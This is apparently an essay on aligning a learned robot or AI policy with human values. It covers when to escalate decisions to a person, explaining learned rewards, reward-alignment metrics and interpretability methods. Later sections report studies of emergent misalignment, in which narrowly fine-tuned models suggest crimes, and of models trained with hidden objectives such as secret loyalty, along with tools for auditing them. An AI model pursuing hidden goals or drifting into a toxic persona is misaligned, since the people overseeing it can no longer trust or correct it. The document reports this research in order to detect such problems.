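The robot misses 10 of the 50 sensitive cases, or 20%, and half of its calls to the nurse are needless. It sorts 950 of the 1,000 decisions correctly, the same number as a robot that never called her would. The nurse notices all 40 needless calls and can complain about them, but she may never learn of the 10 missed cases. If the robot learns from her complaints alone, it will call her less often and probably miss more sensitive cases.

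A lower threshold would catch more of the sensitive cases. Suppose the robot handed over 200 decisions, including 48 of the 50 sensitive ones. It would miss 8 fewer cases but call the nurse 120 more times, which is worthwhile if a missed case is worse than 15 extra calls. However, 152 of the 200 calls would be needless, and the nurse might stop taking them seriously.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a general rule for this trade-off. A machine should hand over a decision when its probability of being right is below

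1 − (cost of asking) / (cost of a mistake)

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the threshold for deciding without asking is 75% confidence. In tests on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, eight language models had thresholds ranging from about 53% to above 90%, even though the penalties were the same, and most overestimated their own accuracy. After one model was trained to work through the calculation, it chose almost perfectly when told how accurate its predictions were, and correctly about 84% of the time when not told.

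The rule helps only if the machine is uncertain when it should be. A robot that has learned to protect gowns may be almost certain that it can drive past a patient in ordinary clothes. Language models may also hesitate less than people over moral choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of transplant decisions, they expressed indecision far less often than human respondents.

Engineers could avoid relying on the machine's judgement by assigning authority in advance. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes full autonomy for low-risk tasks, human supervision for moderate-risk ones and human decisions for high-risk ones. This works best when a task's risk is stable, but even a low-risk task such as carrying linen becomes riskier if someone falls in front of the robot.

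Testing the robot's recognition is also difficult because there may be no agreed list of sensitive cases. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) instead checks whether a language model identifies the same moral features after changes that should not matter. On the ward, an engineer could show the robot the same patient with and without a gown. If the robot called the nurse only when the patient wore a gown, it would fail the test, and the engineer could establish this without settling what the nurse ought to decide. A robot that ignored the patient both times would pass, so the engineer would still need some cases that everyone agrees are sensitive.

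### Time pressure, blame and habit

Critics can cite the triage study to argue that a person under time pressure has no real chance to decide. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that repeated requests are a burden, and that handing over a decision achieves little if the person lacks context, time or expertise. Defenders can reply that the machine saves time by taking the ordinary cases, and the good guideline results under dynamic allocation support this reply. The case for handing over a decision depends heavily on what happens while the machine waits. The ward robot can usually stop by the wall, but a triage patient deteriorates. In one test scenario in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), an agent has instructions to wait for legal review while evidence suggests that only immediate action will prevent a harmful spill. If the agent waits, it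 makes a moral choice before any person can answer.

The person may also get the blame without having had any real influence. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements where people without meaningful control are there only to absorb liability. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how restricted choice affects people who oversee a drone. Their 274 participants saw six possible actions in each emergency, and a support system left six, four, two or one of them available. Participants with one available action decided more accurately but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, but were no more accurate.

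This result gives defenders some support, because removing bad options need not weaken responsibility as long as a real choice remains. But designers might respond by adding a second option just for show. For example, a nurse who can only press "approve" or watch the delivery fail has no real choice, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the route.

Habit is harder to answer, because people can fail to use influence they have. The professionals in the triage study deferred to advice from non-experts, and the firefighting participants let the agent make most of the decisions it had wrongly kept. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a student thesis at Radboud University, people doing triage with a biased adviser failed to compensate for its bias. The firefighting participants intervened more when they were shown possible consequences, but the effect was modest, and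 the researchers had written those consequences themselves. A ward robot would have to predict the consequences, and if it had not recognised that someone in ordinary clothes was a patient, its list would not mention that somebody might get hurt.

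## Explaining the learned reward back to the human

The nurse would be more likely to notice that the robot overlooks patients in ordinary clothes if she could see what it had learned. If a screen showed a large weight on hospital gowns and none on patients, she could object before anybody got hurt. Some researchers want the machine to report its estimate of the reward to its teacher, who can then correct the estimate.

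### Teaching in both directions

Fisac and colleagues assumed that a human teacher could track the robot's belief, but a nurse who watches a robot stop for every patient in a gown sees no sign that anything is wrong. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people teach faster and better when they can see the gaps in the agent's estimate of the reward.

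*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) gave this two-way process its name. The robot estimates the human's reward from what she does, and she estimates the robot's current reward from its explanations. Suppose the nurse's weights are −3 for each patient disturbed, −2 for each doorway blocked and −1 for each minute taken, but the robot has learned −3, 0 and −1. Without an explanation, she might spend an afternoon demonstrating detours around resting patients, which the robot already values correctly. If an explanation shows her the 0 for doorways, she can demonstrate how to keep them clear instead.

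*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people teach robots better when the robots explain their proposals. Each of 135 participants commanded three simulated robot scouts crossing a dangerous map. Only the participant knew how much each of four goals mattered: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. The scouts proposed moves, and the participant accepted or rejected each one. A third of the participants saw only the proposals. Another third also saw a sentence about each proposal's main benefit. The rest saw the benefit, the costs, and how the scouts' estimate of each goal's importance was changing.

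The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. The scouts learned the same way in all three groups, so the improvement came from better feedback.

The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant, although participants with full explanations had a more accurate idea of what the scouts believed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have had no attention to spare for the extra detail, or that accepting and rejecting proposals was too crude a way to use it. The second possibility matters on the ward, where a nurse who learns that the robot puts too much weight on gowns can't correct this with an approval button if every patient she meets is wearing a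 gown.

### Ways to explain a reward

One family of explanations describes the reward's features, which are the properties of a situation or trip that it counts. The robot can list every weight, as in the doorway example, but the list would be long for a reward with forty features, and *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) links full information to a higher workload. The robot could show only a subset, such as the five largest weights, but the mistake may be in a weight it leaves out. It could also group several features into an abstraction such as "consideration for patients". Abstractions are quick to read, but if a designer has put "patient ahead" and "gown ahead" in the same group, the nurse will see a high score for consideration and no sign of the error.

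Other explanations show behaviour and leave the person to infer the reward. The robot can play example trajectories, recordings or simulations of whole trips that score well. It can also summarise important states, where its choice matters most. Importance is often measured as the difference between the highest and lowest Q-value in a state. Such a summary would probably leave out encounters with patients in ordinary clothes, for the same reason that Dispoto and colleagues' surrogate could neglect them.

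A Q-value split by reward component gives more detail about a single choice. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) shows that if the reward is a weighted sum of components, the Q-value is too:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ is the future reward that the agent can expect from component i alone, and wᵢ is that component's weight. Suppose the ward robot has stopped for a patient in a gown, and its screen shows these weighted values:

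| Component | Stop | Drive on | Advantage of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual delivery | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Patient | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Gown | 0.0 | −4.0 | +4.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0.5 | +2.5 |

The robot was right to stop, but without the gown component the advantage of stopping would be −1.5, so the robot would probably drive at the same patient if the patient wore ordinary clothes. The nurse can discover this without seeing it happen.

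*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same comparison for an agent playing a video game. Moving left scored 0.396 higher than moving left and firing on the gopher component and 0.047 lower on the ground component, so the gopher component explained the choice. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) applies the split to the important states in a policy summary. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also divides each component by time step, which would show whether the robot expects to lose points now or ten minutes from now.

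### Measuring what the person has understood

An explanation is useful only if the person comes away with an accurate idea of the reward. Sanneman and Shah proposed four ways to test whether she does. In a free response, she describes the reward in her own words. In feature selection, she picks from a list the features that affect the reward. In preference questions, she says which of two trajectories scores higher under the robot's reward. In a best demonstration, she shows the trajectory she thinks would score highest.

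Suppose the nurse has given her lessons about doorways, and the robot's weights are now −3, −2 and −1. She underestimates how much it has learned and thinks the weight on doorways is only −0.5. The robot can take four routes:

| Route | Patients disturbed | Doorways blocked | Minutes | Robot's reward | Nurse's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back corridor | 0 | 0 | 7 | −7 | −7 |
| Main corridor | 0 | 2 | 5 | −9 | −6 |
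| Day room | 2 | 0 | 4 | −10 | −10 |
| Lift lobby | 1 | 1 | 6 | −11 | −9.5 |

When asked to describe the reward, she mentions patients and time but forgets doorways. Given a list of six features, she correctly picks the three that count. She then answers a preference question about each of the six pairs of routes, and demonstrates the main corridor as the best route. With simple scoring from 0 to 1, her results are:

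| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | reward features mentioned / features in the reward | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Feature selection | features classified correctly / features listed | 6/6 = 1 |
| Preference questions | pairs answered correctly / pairs shown | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Best demonstration | (R(hers) − R(worst)) / (R(best) − R(worst)) | (−9 + 11) / (−7 + 11) = 0.5 |

R is the robot's reward for a route. She gives two wrong answers, that the robot prefers the main corridor to the back corridor and that it prefers the lift lobby to the day room.

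Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, examined the measures in an experiment with human participants. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for scores that rise and fall together and so may reflect the same underlying quality. Sanneman (2023) reports in a doctoral thesis that the analysis found two components of reward alignment. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's. Policy alignment is how similar the person's choice of behaviour under the reward would be to the agent's.

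The nurse does better on features, averaging 0.83 on the first two measures and 0.58 on the other two. She knows which features count but gets one weight wrong, which is enough to change the best route. A porter who has watched the robot for months might instead predict its route every time but wrongly think it picks corridors because they are quiet. His mistake will show only when the robot moves to a building where the quietest corridor is full of doorways.

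Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show that two estimates of a person's reward weights can be equally accurate and still lead a robot to choose paths of different value to that person. Their argument applies equally well when the robot explains its learned weights to the person. In their example, a person gives equal weight to a short path and a smooth one, 0.5 each. One estimate is 0.4 and 0.6, and the other is 0.6 and 0.4, so both are equally close to the truth. On one journey, the first estimate leads to a path worth −5.92 to the person and the second to one worth −6.36, when the best possible is −5.84. On another journey, the second estimate leads to the best path, worth −3.39, and the first to one worth −3.56.

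They also prove that an estimate arbitrarily close, but not identical, to the true weights can still lead to an unlimited loss of reward in the worst case. In simulations of three robot tasks, the average correlation between the closeness of the weights and the reward earned was 0.41 to 0.45, so accurate weights helped, but not reliably.

Someone checking for the gown error therefore needs both kinds of measure. While all the patients wear gowns, the nurse can predict every stop and score perfectly on policy alignment. Only a question about features would reveal that she and the robot have different reasons for stopping.

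### Asking what a reward depends on

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) turns that question into a procedure. In its example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers stop for people walking dogs, but no recording shows a dog on its own. The car might learn to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for every object, including a plastic bag. All four rewards fit the recordings, but the intended one is "pedestrians or dogs".

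The procedure starts with inverse reinforcement learning, which gives each possible reward function a probability. A human tester then picks a situation from the recordings and asks the agent to explain its reward there. The agent uses the most probable reward function to report the reward and each feature's influence on it. If the tester rejects the explanation, the agent offers another based on a different reward function that has not been ruled out, and the tester says which is closer to the right reasoning. The algorithm updates the probabilities and repeats the tests until the agent passes all of them.

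On the ward, the nurse could ask about an ordinary encounter with a patient in a gown. The robot might attribute all 5 points for stopping to "gown" and none to "patient". She rejects this and prefers an alternative that attributes all 5 to "patient". She doesn't have to think of a patient in ordinary clothes, or put one in front of the robot, because she only has to recognise that the robot gave a bad reason for a good decision.

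For rewards that are weighted sums, Mahmud and colleagues calculate how much the answers help. If the tester can supply the exact influence of each feature, one answer settles all the weights. If she can only rank pairs of random explanations, each ranking halves the set of possible rewards on average. Removing x% of them takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

rankings, or seven to remove 99%. The type of explanation also matters. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affect the output, show how strong an influence is but not whether it is positive or negative. Even a perfect answer in this form leaves up to 2ᵈ possible rewards for d features. With ten features, that is 1,024.

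The tests of the procedure covered five simulated settings, each with features that always occurred together in training or dangers that were missing from it. Adding recordings stopped helping after 128 for simple rewards and 1,024 for neural-network rewards, because the extra ones contained nothing new. Ranking explanations did help, although it took 64 rankings for the simple rewards and 256 for the neural-network rewards. In a game where coins and enemies changed colour after training, the standard method earned 0 on average. With ranked explanations, the agent earned 29.11 out of a possible 29.34.

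These experiments had no human testers, and a nurse would find it tedious to rank 64 pairs of explanations. She could also misjudge some of them when the reward is not a simple sum. Suppose the robot gets 5 points for stopping when there is a patient, a gown or both ahead. With p and g equal to 1 when a patient or a gown is present, the reward is 5(p + g − pg). An explanation based on the gradient, which measures how the reward changes as each feature changes, assigns 5(1 − g) to the patient and 5(1 − p) to the gown. For a patient in a gown, both are 0. The robot would appear to ignore the patient, and the nurse might reject the reward even though it gives the robot 5 points for stopping for any patient.

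The tester and the robot also need to share a vocabulary of features. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), which designs short tests of whether a robot's values match a person's, lists its biggest assumptions as this shared vocabulary and a reward that is a weighted sum of those features. According to Mahmud and colleagues, the tests can detect a misaligned reward but can't repair it.

Developers of language models face a similar problem, because a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers has no list of weights to read. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) labels features in the training data as desired or undesired and measures how strongly each influenced the reward model. A developer could use this to find out whether a model rewards an answer for being helpful or merely for sounding positive.

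### Comparing rankings of behaviour

A person who can't judge weights or explanations may still be able to rank recordings. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how well the ranking implied by a reward function agrees with the person's:

σ = (P − Q) / √[ (P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀) ]

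P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In the paper's example, a reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward function's ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six pairs, and subtracting the one disagreement from the five agreements gives (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Each of the three rewards looked reasonable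 on its own, and the fault appeared only when someone ranked the risky policy against the parked car.

The coefficient is also unaffected by some differences between reward functions that don't matter. Engineers often speed up training by adding hints to the reward, such as a bonus for getting closer to the destination. In one standard form, the hint at each step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a score to each state. Over an endless run the hints cancel out except for −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every trajectory from the same starting state. The rankings and the coefficient therefore don't change, even though the reward function looks different to someone reading it.

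Whether the coefficient reveals the gown error depends on which recordings the nurse ranks. Suppose the robot's reward is 5 for stopping for a gown, −5 for driving at one and −1 for any delay. If the nurse ranks two recordings of a gowned patient, one in which the robot stops and one in which it drives on, the coefficient is 1. Suppose she also ranks two similar recordings of a patient in ordinary clothes, and considers both stops equally good and both failures to stop equally bad. With the gowned patient, stopping scores 4 and driving on scores −5, but with the patient in ordinary clothes, stopping scores −1 and driving on scores 0. Three pairs agree with her ranking, one disagrees and two are tied only in her ranking, so the coefficient falls to 2 / √(4 × 6) = 0.41. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking varied behaviour for this reason. In their test setting, coefficients based on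 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with coefficients based on 1,200.

The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The participants chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that had to find food on a small grid but could not eat while thirsty. They also saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly by an expert, though the researchers had generated it from the agent's score on the task.

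| Information given | Better reward function chosen | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. Participants also tended to decide faster with the coefficient, but those differences were not significant and did not include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

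Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for landing a spacecraft, using an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the six reward functions designed with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five designed without it. Both groups were tiny, and results varied widely within each. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also built a version that a program can maximise directly. An engineer who trains a reward function this way would need new comparisons to check it, because the training aims to raise the coefficient on the old ones.

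### When the reward is right and the robot is wrong

All of these methods check a reward function, or a person's understanding of one. Suppose the nurse has used them successfully, and the robot's reward now has a weight of 5 on patients and 0 on gowns. Engineers then train a new policy on this reward in a simulation of the original ward, where every patient wears a gown. In that simulation, a policy that stops for gowns gets the same reward as one that stops for patients. If training produces the policy that stops for gowns, the robot will still drive at patients in ordinary clothes, even though the weights on the nurse's screen are correct.

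Mahmud and colleagues largely avoided this problem by computing a policy from the learned reward in the test settings, so correcting the reward also corrected the behaviour. A robot whose network learned its policy before it arrived on the ward lacks this safeguard. *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* (Saisubramanian, 2024) also points out that when an agent misbehaves, it is hard to tell whether it learned the wrong reward or planned badly with the right one.

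The split Q-value is closer to the robot's behaviour than the other explanations are, provided that the robot chooses the action with the highest total, because the numbers on the screen then determine its choice. But a neural network estimates each component, and the one labelled "patient" may respond to gowns rather than patients, as the detector behind a readable rule may.

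## Examining the policy from the inside

Outside the original ward, a policy that stops for gowns behaves differently from one that stops for patients, so their networks must differ. People who favour examining the policy think engineers should look for that difference directly, because the network, unlike a surrogate, picks the robot's actions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) similarly argues that a language model's articulate answer to a moral question doesn't reveal which internal features produced it, or whether the decision depended on the ethically relevant information.

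The ward robot's network passes each camera image through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a score for each action. Engineers can record every activation, and they can change one and let the rest of the computation continue. Working out what the activations represent is harder.

### Attribution and probes

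Saliency maps are a form of input attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. One common method calculates how much the score for stopping would change if each pixel changed slightly, and makes the most influential pixels brightest. If the bright area were a clock on the wall, an engineer would know something was wrong. The map helps less with gowns, because a gown and the person wearing it occupy the same pixels. Each map also describes only one image. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating sensitivity at one input as evidence of how a model generally behaves.

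A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can read a concept from the activations. The engineer leaves the network unchanged, shows it images labelled "person" or "no person", and records the activations h at one layer. A separate program then looks for weights w and a constant b that make

w · h + b

positive when there is a person and negative when there isn't. Suppose a layer has three activations, 2, 0 and 1, the weights are 1.5, −1 and 0.5, and b is −2. The total is 3 + 0 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, so the probe reports a person. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and activations that lie further in that direction give a higher total.

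A probe can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the policy. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probe may detect something that accompanies the concept, and later layers may never use the information it finds. For example, a "person" probe trained on images from the original ward may detect gowns rather than people.

A powerful enough probe can also learn the labels by itself. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes Hewitt and Liang's check for this. They gave each word a random label and trained a second probe to predict those labels. If the first probe scores 97% on the real labels and the second scores 90% on the random ones, most of the first probe's success comes from its capacity to memorise.

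### Information that a network doesn't use

Engineers can find out whether a network uses some information by changing that information and watching the output. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from the first run into the second. If the second output moves towards the first, the copied activations influence the result.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probing in a network that counts black shapes on a white grid. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the grid, plus a summary for the whole image. They gave it an image with two shapes and the same image with one shape deleted, then copied the activations for the remaining shape.

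Copying the shapes' middle-layer activations from the two-shape run made the network answer "two" for the image with one shape, yet probes recovered the count poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the shapes' activations with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those activations no longer changed the answer. An engineer with only a probe would have looked for the count in the wrong layers.

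Engineers can also delete information or add it. If v is a direction of length 1, such as one that a probe has found, the two operations are

removal: h′ = h − (h · v) v

steering: h′ = h + α v

where α sets how hard to push. Removal tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. Steering tests whether the direction can produce the behaviour, which it might do even if the network hardly uses it in ordinary operation.

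Removal needs a control, because deleting almost anything may disturb a network. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced removal as a check on probes, therefore also deleted the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much the network needed the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds, from later work, that a removal should delete all of the targeted information and leave unrelated information alone.

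### Cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to locate a goal inside a trained policy network. Other researchers had trained the network to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

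Mini and colleagues first studied behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the two goals required different routes. Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A formula using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, was right 82.4% of the time. The network seems to have learned both goals and to switch between them depending on the situation. A ward robot might likewise give way to people at close range and to gowns further off. If so, there would be no single answer to which of the two norms it had learned.

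About halfway through, the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids called channels. By looking at pictures of the channels, the researchers found 11 that were most active at the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision point in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

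The researchers also redirected the network by hand. When they set a single activation to +5.5, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. To measure this control, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps leading to the chosen square. In small mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have tracked it in other ways that they had not found.

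Adding and subtracting a steering vector did not have equal and opposite effects. The researchers subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner worked when they added it but not when they subtracted it. Someone who tried only one operation on each vector could have wrongly dismissed either of them.

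### Plans in a puzzle game

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent with no built-in planner could be planning. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They avoided saliency maps because they thought these depended too much on subjective interpretation.

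The researchers first guessed that a planning agent would represent two things about each square of the board. These were the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Both depend on future moves, so the researchers had to watch each game to the end before they could label the squares.

The researchers deliberately kept the probes small, giving each one 160 parameters and only the 32 activations for one square. These probes predicted both concepts far better than probes that received the board itself, which suggests that the agent had computed the answers and the probes were only reading them. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the agent was improving a plan.

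To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at each square of the short route, and the vector for moving along the long route at its start. The edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

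| Edited plan | Directions added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | From probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Path of a box | From probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Path of a box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked about 30% of the time in five of the six cases. Without this control, a 30% success rate for the probe directions might have looked like evidence of planning.

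If the ward robot forms plans of this kind, an engineer might read from its activations that it is about to cut through the day room, in time to stop it. But the plan would show only the robot's intended route. The engineer would still need to find out whether the robot stops in response to the person or the gown.

### Splitting activations into features

Probes find only concepts that somebody has thought to label. Nor can engineers simply read the activations one at a time, because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that approximates each list of activations as a sum:

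h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature. Each f is the strength of that feature for the current input, and b is a constant. There may be many more features than activations, but training forces nearly all the strengths to zero for any one input. The engineer then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and names the feature. If a feature of the ward robot responded most strongly to images of gowns, including a gown hanging on a rail, the engineer could discover the problem without having suspected it.

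The sum only approximates the policy's activations, so the method can't show whatever the sum leaves out, and the name given to each feature is the engineer's guess. Robots may also be harder to study than language models. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions that a robot policy's activations may not divide into clean concepts at all.

Sparse autoencoders have helped to explain how narrow training can have broad moral effects in language models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model then suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on another model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers. Like the nurse's button,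 the grader gave only a single number, but the model learned much more than to give wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues compared the strengths of 2.1 million features before and after training. They picked the 1,000 that had increased most on their test questions, then steered the model with each one. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misbehave and subtracting them made the retrained models behave better. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Its increase separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main experiments.

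The feature also gave an early warning by becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the test for misaligned answers. Visible misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for computer code. On the ward, a similar check might reveal the robot's growing reliance on gowns before anyone saw it make a mistake.

Later work supports the general picture but shows that the relevant features have to be separated from many unrelated ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play grew stronger in all the models, but most of the features that changed the most had no apparent connection with alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the persona directions before any harmful training,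 which makes it more likely that they are a cause of the misbehaviour than a by-product.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it on demand, and had copies of the model from before and after a short period of training. They contrast this with searching for unknown problems, citing work by Marks and colleagues (2025) on models with hidden objectives.

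*AuditBench* (2026) measures that harder search using 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that the model doesn't admit to when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with various tools. Tools that examine a model's internals could help, but the agent did best with tools that only question the model and study its answers. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent. These results are evidence against relying on internal methods alone, though they may partly reflect how well the agent used them.

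### Moral concepts in language models

Several groups have looked specifically for moral concepts. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models using a psychological theory that divides morality into five foundations, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction for care, they averaged the activations for scenarios about care and subtracted the average for scenarios about other things, such as breaches of social convention. They then steered the models along these directions and had them answer a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering with ten sparse features usually worked at least as well.

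Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations. The probes' six directions were distinct but related, with an average similarity of 0.26 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average for a set of non-moral concepts was 0.013. However, each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, and the geometry of these directions doesn't show what the model does with them.

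These studies make it plausible that models represent moral concepts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tests whether moral judgement also depends on those representations. The paper points out that a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, asks for a judgement of conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the answer might respond to any of these, just as the ward robot might respond to the gown or the person.

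To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in only a few words. Some pairs differed morally, some by another standard such as good manners or prudence, and some only in how good a thing or situation was. Five people who didn't know the purpose rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers showed each pair to 14 models with and without the word "morally".

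In each model, they had already located ten attention heads (components that carry information between words) whose activations changed moral answers. These heads were about as important for other norms, such as those against rude remarks. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on non-moral norms, was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. Removing the ten heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct on a separate set of 400 scenarios, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

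The sparse features that had seemed moral did worse. Most of them responded much more to the word "morally" or "ethically" than to what the phrase was about. An engineer who had labelled them "moral" after seeing only moral prompts would have mistaken a response to those words for a response to moral content.

The models nevertheless contained information about which standard applied. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they favoured the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time. But they used this information only a little: removing the direction that carried it weakened moral preferences by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. This need not contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that steering along moral directions can change answers, but it suggests that a strong steering effect is a poor guide to how much a model relies on a concept without steering.

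### The gown and the person

The same test would apply to the ward robot. Suppose an engineer has found a "gown" feature and a "person" feature, each with a strength of 1 when present and 0 when absent, and that the network in effect calculates

z = 4 × gown + 0.5 × person − 2

and stops with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The engineer doesn't know this formula, but can edit the two features and record what happens.

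| Scene | Edit | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Patient in a gown | None | 92% |
| Patient in a gown | Remove "gown" | 18% |
| Patient in a gown | Remove "person" | 88% |
| Empty corridor | None | 12% |
| Empty corridor | Add "gown" | 88% |
| Empty corridor | Add "person" | 18% |

Probes would find both the "gown" and "person" features whenever a patient in a gown was in view, but the edits show that the robot's decision to stop depends much more on "gown". Removing that feature lowers the probability of stopping by 74 percentage points, while removing "person" lowers it by 4.

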